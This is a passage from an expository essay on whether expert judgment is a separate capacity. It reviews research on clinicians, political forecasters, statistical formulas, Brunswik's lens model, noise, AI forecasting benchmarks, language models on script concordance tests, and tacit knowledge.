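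She can also learn from other people. Kahneman and Klein say that fire commanders learn from fires they have imagined and discussed as well as from those they have fought. Similarly, ten executives who each describe ten acquisitions can learn from a hundred. But this works only if they report their failures as carefully as their successes, and people who write about business seldom do. Kahneman and Klein criticize a genre of books celebrating leaders who trusted their gut, many of whom may have just been lucky. A mentor who learned from such stories would pass on the same bias.

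Understanding causes can reduce the need for experience with similar cases. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a commander at a burning skyscraper with damaged heat shielding around its steel, who has probably never seen such a fire and so lacks the experience to rely on intuition. But an engineer who knows how steel weakens as it heats could still estimate how long the building will stand, because other people have tested steel many times. An executive may have a theory about why mergers fail, such as a clash of company cultures, but it has probably been tested much less, and it is easy to invent an explanation for a deal after seeing how it went.

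Klein's "premortem" is one way for a team to use what its members already know. The members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. The leader reads out a reason, then everyone else contributes. This can bring out a worry that someone was reluctant to raise, but it can't reveal facts that nobody in the room knows.

Someone with few cases of their own can therefore still judge well, but only by relying more on inference and on other people's experience.

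### Clinicians and political experts

Clinical psychology provides a large test of whether people judge better as they gain experience. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians. The studies compared the clinicians' clinical or educational experience with how accurately they judged such things as a patient's diagnosis or likely progress. Earlier reviewers had generally concluded that experience made no difference, but the meta-analysis found that more experienced clinicians were more accurate, though only slightly, with an effect size of *d* = 0.12.

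The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a value of 0.12 means that a randomly chosen clinician with more experience would be more accurate than one with less about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if experience made no difference. Researchers who repeated the analysis for studies from 1997 to 2010, with 6,685 clinicians, found a similar effect of 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.26.

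Despite these results, people may still be able to learn clinical judgment from experience. Many psychologists practice for years but rarely find out whether a diagnosis was right. The average also combines tasks where experience may help a lot with tasks where it may not help at all. But a hospital that chose a psychologist for a difficult diagnosis based only on seniority would have little reason to expect a better answer.

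*Systematic review* examined research on physicians' years in practice and the quality of their care. Only 2 percent of the studies found that care improved with years in practice on every outcome, and the paper concludes that physicians who have practised longer may be at risk of providing lower-quality care. One possible reason is that they learned from older textbooks, so the problem would be out-of-date knowledge rather than failing judgment. Experience matters more at the start of a career. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety resource run by the US government, one study found that emergency physicians with more than a year and a half of experience were less likely to make errors, and that the errors weren't related to age.

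The psychologist Philip Tetlock found something similar in politics. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. From the 1980s until 2003 he asked them for tens of thousands of forecasts, many about whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. The experts had to give a probability for each possibility, so Tetlock could score them once the outcome was known. On average they did worse than if they had given all three the same probability.

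The specialists forecast no more accurately in their own field than well-informed people forecasting outside theirs. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did worse than both groups. So some knowledge of a country or an economy made forecasts more accurate, but specialist knowledge added almost nothing more.

Kahneman and Klein blame the environment for political experts' poor long-term forecasts. They think such forecasting is impossible because small accidents can have enormous effects. Hitler, Stalin and Mao could each have been born female, and nobody could have predicted how the twentieth century would have gone then. But this explanation may be too strong. Experts could also fail because they get little feedback and seldom keep score, and some amateurs have since forecast political events over shorter periods quite well. Tetlock's results are strong evidence against trusting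 political experts' long-term forecasts, but weaker evidence that nobody could do better.

### From lived to recorded experience

If judgment comes partly from stored cases, a machine might learn it from other people's cases without having lived through any. The objection that experts can't say what they know seems only partly right. Some nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. In research published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked the nurses to go through particular incidents in detail. The cues they identified this way included some that hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

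Researchers then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned the cues into a course for new nurses. This shows that knowledge can be written down even when the people who have it couldn't explain it themselves. The course may not have captured everything the experienced nurses noticed, and new nurses still have to recognise the signs in a real baby.

Records also help with the shortage of cases. A bank that pools the work of a thousand loan officers can learn from far more defaults than any one officer will see, and a database of mergers can hold thousands of deals. But pooling doesn't fix bad feedback. A model trained on records from the typhoid physician's ward would learn that his hunches were accurate. Records from other wards could reveal the mistake, because patients there wouldn't fall ill at the same rate after a similar hunch. Similarly, a bank's records won't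 show whether rejected applicants would have repaid unless the bank lends to some of them.

The script concordance test, used in medicine, comes close to measuring experienced judgment. It gives a short description of a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact. For example, a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung and then learns that the patient has high blood pressure. The test-taker rates how much this changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 to +2. Examiners compare the answer with those of a panel of experienced clinicians and give partial credit for answers that only some of the panel chose (Hudon, 2025, *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*).

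An answer's score is usually the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose nine of fifteen experts say that the high blood pressure changes nothing, four say −1 and two say +1. Then 0 gets full credit, −1 gets 4/9, or 0.44, and +1 gets 2/9, or 0.22. A confident +2 gets no credit. The experts themselves would average only about 75 percent on this question, so a model's score should be compared with doctors' scores rather than with 100 percent.

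In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Liam McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten language models and compared their results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 fully qualified attending physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models, at 67.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 63.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1 percent. The models matched or beat students on several of the examinations but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

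The models' main weakness was overreacting to irrelevant facts. In about 30 percent of the questions, the new fact was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The models treated these facts as significant about 90 percent of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, while experienced clinicians generally ignored them. PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible, but the evidence is mixed. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an early version of the study, found that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored lower than the simpler GPT-4o. However, o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest.

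These results show that the models were trained on a great deal of medical text without learning to revise an opinion as experienced doctors do. They don't show that models can't learn this from records. Medical texts usually describe findings because they matter, so the training data may have included few examples of facts that change nothing, which doctors see every day. Training on questions like these might correct the problem, in which case the cause was a gap in the records.

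*Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used the same kind of test, points out that the test's scores reflect agreement with expert opinion, not an external standard. This is a problem if experts can share a mistaken habit, as the typhoid physician's colleagues might have done. Replacing the panel with AI wouldn't solve it. Hudon tried this with six AI systems and concluded that they could reliably simulate expert reasoning, but he compared their answers only with those of 25 second-year students.

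Checking models against actual diagnoses can give a very different result. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 series on 76 real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that the model got 67.1 percent right at triage, when doctors know least about a patient, while two physicians got 50.0 and 55.3 percent. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* notes that the model's lead was no longer statistically significant by admission, when more information was available. Yet o1-preview had scored only about 58 percent on the script concordance questions. A model can apparently reach the right diagnosis more often than a doctor while responding to individual facts in a way that doctors consider wrong.

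All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and their script concordance scores don't show how the much stronger current models would do. Newer research hasn't settled the question. In April 2026, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* described a test of 21 models that were good at naming the final diagnosis when they had full information. They failed more than 80 percent of the time when asked earlier to list the conditions that might explain the symptoms. This seems to conflict with the *Science* study, where the model did best against physicians when information was scarce. But listing every possibility is a different task from naming the most likely one, and a model could be good at only one of them.

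In the *Science* study, the model also read notes that clinicians had already written. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, reports a co-author's caution about this reliance on notes and about signals that never appear in text, such as how ill a patient looks. Someone in the emergency room had already decided that a patient's grey skin was worth recording and the colour of his coat was not. A fairer test of whether recorded experience can replace lived experience would give a model video and sound from the room and check whether it recognises, without being told, that the grey skin matters.

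## How much of judgment a forecast or a formula captures

Once somebody has recorded a patient's grey skin, age and blood pressure, a doctor can weigh the observations mentally to make a prediction, or a formula can add them up using fixed weights. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two methods in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He found about twenty studies in which people and formulas had predicted the same thing, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a patient would recover from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the people or better.

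In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies comparing predictions by formulas and human experts. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. On average the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. The experts' experience made no difference to this result, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person they were making predictions about.

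If judgment were a separate capacity that improved predictions, the experts in these studies should have predicted better than the formulas. They rarely did, even though they often had information that the formulas lacked. Nearly half of the comparisons were roughly ties, so the results don't show that formulas always predict better. The studies also cover only tasks with enough past outcomes to build and test a formula, so they include parole decisions but nothing like Effron's takeover bid.

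Meehl knew that people sometimes have good reason to overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. The feud between the chief executives may have been a similarly good reason. But people allowed to overrule a formula also do so for bad reasons, and if they do so often enough, the formula alone will be more accurate.

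### A model of the expert

A formula built to imitate an expert's judgments can also be more accurate than the expert. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test results whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the test scores, without using the correct diagnoses. The clinicians' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The formulas averaged 0.31.

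In a 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, Robyn Dawes found that a formula imitating the admissions committee predicted how the faculty would later rate students better than the committee itself did. The formula's scores correlated 0.25 with the faculty's later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the committee's. Dawes could only follow students who were admitted, which makes each figure hard to interpret on its own, but the comparison between them is fair.

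A formula that copies an admissions officer's judgment can be better than the officer because it applies her usual weights to every applicant. An officer who normally cares twice as much about grades as about references won't do so every time. She may be tired, or she may have just read a brilliant application that makes the next one look dull.

The formula could succeed without capturing anything subtle about the expert, however. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that formulas with equal weights also beat the experts, and that formulas with random weights usually did too, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. In the admissions data, equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. So the committee's useful knowledge was largely about which facts to look at and whether each was a good or bad sign. That knowledge sounds like experience, and it can be written down as a short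 list.

### Measuring what the formula misses

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgment as looking at the world through a lens made of cues, the observable facts that an expert uses to predict an outcome. Researchers turned his idea into an equation in 1964. It starts with two linear formulas, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. One formula predicts the outcome, and the other predicts the expert's judgment. The equation is:

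*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r* is the expert's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ is how closely the first formula's predictions match the outcomes. It is low if the cues say little about what will happen.
- *R*ₛ is how closely the second formula's predictions match the expert's judgments. It is high if the expert uses the cues consistently.
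- *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the expert gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
- *C* is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is positive if outcomes tend to be better than the first formula predicts in the same cases where the expert is more optimistic than usual.

The first half of the equation is the accuracy an expert gets from using the cues as a linear formula would, and the second half is the accuracy they get from everything else. Defenders of judgment can therefore test their view by measuring *C*, which should be well above zero if experts know valid things that a linear formula misses.

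Suppose an expert has *R*ₑ = 0.8, *R*ₛ = 0.7, *G* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.1. The first half is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The second is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.714, or about 0.043, so the expert's accuracy is about 0.55. The model of the expert uses the same weights but applies them with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The expert would need a *C* of about 0.50 to match the model, because the second half would have to equal 0.216. A formula fitted directly to the outcomes would be more accurate still, at 0.8.

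Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics from five decades of research. Their data came from 78 papers and covered 259 sets of conditions in which people made judgments, from laboratory exercises with invented cues to professionals judging real cases. These are some of their averages:

| Group | *C* | Accuracy of the judges | Accuracy of the models of the judges |
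|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Novices | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Experts | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Field studies | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The median value of *C* was zero, partly because many experiments didn't report it and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases. The assumption was reasonable, because in most laboratory tasks the experimenter makes up the outcomes from the cues and there is nothing else to know. This also means the laboratory studies couldn't have detected much knowledge beyond the formula, even if the same people had plenty of it in their jobs.

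The figures for experts are more informative, although they come from only 27 of the 259 sets of conditions. Experts had a *C* of 0.17, and the models of them were more accurate by only 0.01 or 0.02. Putting the experts' average values into the equation suggests that what they knew beyond the formula contributed about 0.06 of their accuracy of 0.49. They would have matched their own models with a *C* of about 0.23. So experts seem to know something that a linear formula misses, and this knowledge nearly made up for their inconsistency.

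Experts were less accurate than the best linear formulas, which had an average accuracy of 0.74 on the experts' tasks when fitted to the outcomes. That figure is too high, because a formula does better on the cases used to build it than on new ones, but the gap is large. Experts were also less accurate than novices, but their tasks were less predictable, and after allowing for this, Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant difference between the two groups.

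The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 sets of conditions from 86 papers, so its averages may differ slightly. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) argue that earlier reviews did not correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have distorted their estimates and led to wrong explanations of why studies differ.

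### Is *C* judgment?

A positive *C* can arise in two ways. The expert may combine the cues in a way a linear formula can't. For example, a doctor may know that two drugs are each safe alone but dangerous together, while a linear formula only adds their separate risks. Or the expert may use a fact the researchers left out, such as the broken leg.

Neither of these needs a special faculty. A neural network can learn that two drugs are dangerous together if its records include enough patients who took both. Somebody can add a missing fact to the formula's inputs if they know about it and realise that it matters. *C* is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what judgment adds, beyond experience and inference, to predictions in a given task. A defender of the separate faculty would have to show that some of *C* remained after researchers had improved the formula and added the missing facts.

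But *C* leaves out experts' skill at finding the cues. In studies with more than three cues, Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's accuracy was 0.62 when they had to work out the cues for themselves and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied them. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that finding the cues helps. Still, many formulas depend on people to supply their inputs. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn asked three pathologists to examine biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and to rate particular features of each slide and then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the features did, to some extent. The pathologists were bad at combining what they saw, but the formula depended on their ratings because nobody could then program a computer to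 see the same features.

### Noise and superforecasters

In the worked example, perfect consistency would have raised the expert's accuracy from about 0.55 to 0.72 without any new knowledge. Psychologists call unwanted variation in judgments "noise". It differs from bias, which pushes judgments in the same direction each time.

Noise can make forecasts much less accurate, as measured by the Brier score. This common measure is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If events of a certain kind happen 70 percent of the time, someone who always forecasts 70 percent will have an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A noisy forecaster says 50 percent half the time and 90 percent the other half, for no good reason. Her forecasts are right on average, but her average score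 is 0.25, the same as that of someone who knows nothing and always says 50 percent.

Noise also helps explain why some people forecast so well. After his discouraging results with political experts, Tetlock helped run the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The project called the most accurate 2 percent or so superforecasters. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

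In a 2021 paper, Ville Satopää and colleagues used data from these tournaments to divide forecasters' advantages into less bias, more information and less noise. In their model, forecasts contain information when they vary with things that affect the outcome, and noise when they vary with things that don't. They found that training forecasters, putting them in teams and selecting the best ones each improved accuracy, and that reducing noise was an important part of each improvement.

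When most people praise someone's judgment, they usually mean that the person sees something others miss, which would count as better information rather than less noise. Superforecasters did have better information, but part of their advantage was that they avoided changing their forecasts for no good reason. A computer program can do this easily, at least if it gives the same answer every time it gets the same data.

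### AI forecasters

The older formulas needed someone to choose the cues and express them as numbers. Language models can read the news, search for data and answer a question written in ordinary English, so researchers can now compare them with human forecasters on almost any topic.

The best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions, such as whether an interest rate will rise, come from databases, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the models can't have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them when the models make their forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically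 indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that there isn't one, and the comparison has limited data on human forecasters. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute has extrapolated since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters normally work. These objections are fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a reason to find fault. The institute acknowledges that the human forecasts are old and plans to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

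Good Judgment also suspects that some systems largely copy the prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with a published method, tested this using 527 sets of forecasts, most of them by AI systems. On market questions, 442 sets were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and none was significantly more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. The comparison puts participants at a slight disadvantage, because those who received a price got one that was ten days older. But three-quarters of leaderboard entries also did no better than if they had submitted that older price.

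The institute's own simple models did much better when they were given the market price. On an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50, they scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored about 75.6 and Cassi's system about 76.6, but the superforecasters had also seen the prices. A market price already reflects the judgment of everyone who traded, so these scores don't measure how well either side would forecast an event that nobody else had thought about.

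*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a team of the platform's best human forecasters beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The human lead was statistically significant in three of them. The synthesis also casts doubt on several claims that AI had already matched superforecasters, because researchers had tested the systems on past events, and the systems' searches could have turned up information about the outcomes.

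On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, hundreds of participants forecast things like the price of oil and whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. AI systems came first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The contest was live, so nobody could have looked up the answers, but the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Participants also earned more points the longer their forecasts stayed close to the truth, which probably favours a bot that can check the news constantly.

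Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, offers an explanation for this progress. He used to think AI would struggle because it lacks the tacit knowledge people get from living. He now thinks human forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis that would take them too long. An AI can do that analysis. For example, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

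If he is right, some of what looks like a separate capacity is a shortcut that people need because they are slow. He has a stake in the industry, but his explanation fits the tournament results. It works less well where there is little to analyse. The cup's questions ran for about four months, and a forecaster at another AI company, Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge when forecasting years ahead. Nobody has been able to test this properly, because good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough.

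### Choosing between new ventures

Most forecasting questions are about public events, while executives more often have to choose between projects. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a February 2026 draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, tested something closer to that choice. The researchers asked people and language models to predict which of 30 US technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter would raise the most. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered the predictions before the fundraising closed.

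The models and the people all used the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out each project's name and how much it had raised so far. Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons they won. A group of 346 people with managerial experience split the same comparisons, about three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, using paper copies and no technology.

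The researchers then measured how closely each ranking matched the actual order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing averages 0. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45 and the worst 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Gemini put 79 percent of pairs in the right order and the best investor 67 percent, although the paper elsewhere gives about 60 percent for the best human. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's scored 0.67, lower than Gemini alone.

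The models clearly beat the managers, but the evidence that they beat good investors is weaker. The difference between Gemini and the best investor had a *p*-value of 0.063, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Three current students or recent graduates also can't represent the best human investors. The researchers repeated the test with 26 other projects, but only for the models. The models scored somewhat lower, though the strongest ones mostly remained strong. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

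OpenAI's GPT-5 had already summarized each campaign page, picking out the problem, the product, the team and the risks, so nobody had to find these facts or ask the founders anything. The test shows that models can weigh a fixed set of facts about a new venture better than most of the people who tried, but not whether models or people would have been better at collecting those facts.

### What forecasting scores leave out

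In all these tests, somebody else had written the questions. A board considering a takeover has to realise that the seller's feelings about the buyer are worth forecasting before anyone can put a probability on them. Choosing what to forecast may not remain a human task. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions. The forecasting scores don't measure how good those questions are.

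Decisions also need conditional forecasts, which differ from the ones in most tournaments. The board needs to know how likely the seller is to accept an offer of 80 million and how likely to accept 90 million, as well as whether the deal will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* agrees that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional ones. Researchers there thought AI was still behind superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

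Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a board. Suppose buyers usually open with a high offer when they know the seller is reluctant. High and low offers might then succeed equally often, say 60 percent of the time. Someone who knew only this would be right to forecast a 60 percent chance of success after either kind of offer. But they would be wrong to conclude that raising the offer makes no difference, because a reluctant seller might have refused a low one nearly every time. The board needs to know how its own offer would affect the outcome, which usually requires an experiment or a good understanding of how sellers decide.

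Finally, nobody in a forecasting tournament has to act on the forecast. A forecaster who says there is a 60 percent chance of rain has finished the job, but would still need to know which of the two walkers is asking to decide whether to recommend the umbrella.

The Kickstarter results show that a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse choice. The projects raised between $10 and almost $482,000, so an investor who could back only five would mainly need to find the few big successes. The managers' combined ranking was poor overall, but its top five projects raised 85 percent as much as the best possible five. The best investor's ranking was much more accurate overall, but its top five raised only 50 percent as much as the best possible five. Putting two failures in the wrong order lowers the rank correlation but would have almost no effect on the total raised by an investor's five picks,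 whereas leaving out the biggest success would greatly reduce that total.

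## Knowledge of people, institutions and incentives

When colleagues praise an executive's judgment, they often mean she knows whom to trust, how an office really works and who gains from a particular answer. A forecaster or a formula can use this knowledge once somebody supplies it. But people seldom put it in official documents, so a model given only those documents will lack it.

In *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) describe an imaginary student who uses generative AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The analysis is clear and draws on evidence from around the world, but it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and low public trust, so the strategy would almost certainly fail. They call the missing ability contextual judgment. In their view, AI increasingly excels at information and analysis, while people remain responsible for expertise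 and judgment.

A well-reasoned plan can still fail if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose a vaccination plan sends a dose for every child in a district and assumes that 95 percent of doses will stay cold enough to work and 95 percent of families will accept them. It should then protect about 90 percent of the children. If power cuts spoil 30 percent of the doses and only 60 percent of families accept, it will protect 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6).

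Both inputs depend on facts that people can record. Thermometers can log refrigerator temperatures, power companies can log outages, and researchers can survey parents about whether they trust the vaccine. The example doesn't specify a country, so it is unclear whether the student told the model where the campaign would take place. An experienced vaccination officer would probably have asked about refrigeration anyway, but vaccination manuals discuss it at length, and a model could learn the same question from them.

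In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination after religious and political leaders alleged that the vaccine could make girls infertile. Kano, the state that held out longest, resumed in 2004 with vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. The health ministry could have learned from a survey that parents distrusted the vaccine, but it needed more familiarity with Kano to know which leaders the parents listened to and that those leaders cared where the vaccine came from. A model can now learn about the episode from written accounts, but the next refusal may have a different cause.

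### Knowledge of a particular place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all the facts an economy depends on, because millions of people each hold a few of them. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper's advantage over a planner is knowing which ships have room this week, rather than any scientific knowledge. Those ships would leave before that information appeared in the planner's statistics.

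Hayek's remedy was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Computers now record some of the knowledge in his examples. A booking system, for instance, can show every shipper which vessels have space. Prices and booking systems are less help in judging whether a particular official keeps his promises.

The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), used the Greek word *mētis* for the practical skill people acquire by working in one place or at one task for a long time. A harbour pilot, for example, takes over from the captain near port because he knows the local currents and shoals. Scott also points to the "work-to-rule" strike, in which workers slow production by following every regulation exactly. This works because the rules don't fully describe how people get the work done. A model that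 learned about the factory only from its rulebook would probably slow production in the same way.

Scott thinks states lose this kind of knowledge because officials have to simplify a place before they can administer it. A ministry's form may have a yes-or-no box for whether a clinic has a refrigerator. The nurse knows that the refrigerator cuts out whenever the bakery next door starts its ovens, but the form has no space for that, a flaw that a longer form or a phone call to the nurse would fix.

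### What people haven't said and what they can't say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this sort of knowledge tacit, and said that we can know more than we can tell. His example was recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to say how. Machines now recognise faces too. They learned from photographs without anyone having to explain how to do it, much as a neural network can learn about wet floors from past verdicts.

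In *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, Kiesling quotes the sociologist Harry Collins's complaint that Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is". In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

**Relational** tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins explains that they may be keeping it secret or may not realise what somebody else needs to know. A deputy who has dealt with a ministry for years might never mention that its director signs nothing in the week before the budget, because everyone she talks to already knows. Much of what people call judgment about institutions seems to be of this kind, as does knowledge of a feud between two chief executives. Others could learn it from records once somebody writes it down, and Collins agrees that people can make it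 explicit at least a bit at a time.

**Somatic** tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks people could in principle make this explicit too. Somatic knowledge matters much more to a surgeon than to someone deciding which ministry to approach first. An experienced negotiator may notice a hesitation in someone's voice without knowing what she noticed, but a recording would contain the hesitation, and a model could learn from enough recordings with known outcomes.

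Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins's standard example is language. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins likens the connections between brains in a society to those between neurons in a brain. Collins thinks a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on the people who eat bread. He says nobody will be able to make collective knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future, though he allows that some genius may eventually explain it.

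Language models are evidence against this view. Nobody has stated all the rules of English, yet the models write it fluently because they learned its patterns from text. So even when people can't make their knowledge explicit, records can contain enough traces of it for a machine to learn much of what they know.

Collins's newer work concentrates on what people say but don't write down. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to an earlier study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper criticising their standard detectors. The paper was by a physics professor, and one of the physicists called it professionally done, but none of them thought it worth pursuing. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and they recognised it as a typical anti-relativity paper of a sort long out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists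 learn to make such decisions mostly through conversations within closed groups of experts, and that language models do not or cannot currently access these conversations.

A database seems able to provide some of the information behind the physicists' reasons, such as whether the author had accomplished much and whether the journal's contributors mainly cited one another. Collins and Thorne reply that it would be hard to know how much mutual citation is too much. A person would find it hard to choose that threshold, but a model could estimate one from papers that physicists had previously accepted or ignored. Their argument is stronger for a dispute so new that nobody has written about it. But the argument is about access to information, and a model given the physicists' conversations would have much of what Collins and Thorne say it lacks.

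Collins and Thorne make a similar argument about Covid lockdowns, whose success depends partly on people's willingness to comply. They find it very hard to see how computers could contribute, because models get their information about moral codes and social contexts only from what people happen to have written. But a health ministry can partly measure willingness to comply by surveying people or tracking how much they move around once a restriction begins.

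### Useful facts and noise

Instead of arguing about what people know, researchers can check whether it helps. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, provide a simple framework. A judge and an algorithm both try to predict whether a defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date. The algorithm's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded facts such as age and previous convictions. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where:

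- *U* stands for relevant facts that the algorithm doesn't have, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse.
- *ε* is noise, which includes the judge's tiredness and aspects of the defendant's demeanour that say little or nothing about the risk.

The functions *f* and *g* also differ, because a judge may weigh the recorded facts differently from the algorithm. A judge whose *U* is valuable can still predict worse than the algorithm if her predictions are noisy enough or she weighs *X* badly.

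It is hard to tell *U* from *ε*. A judge who sees a defendant looking at the floor may take it for remorse, but the cause could be remorse, shyness or a dislike of video calls. She will feel that she has learned something whichever it is. Only the outcomes of many such cases can show whether looking at the floor predicts anything. Knowledge that predicts outcomes would help make the lens model's *C* positive.

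An override is a human decision that departs from a model's recommendation. Overrides can be used to test whether people have useful information that the model lacks. If people override only when they have such information, their overrides should improve the results, and people who override more often should do at least as well as people who rarely override.

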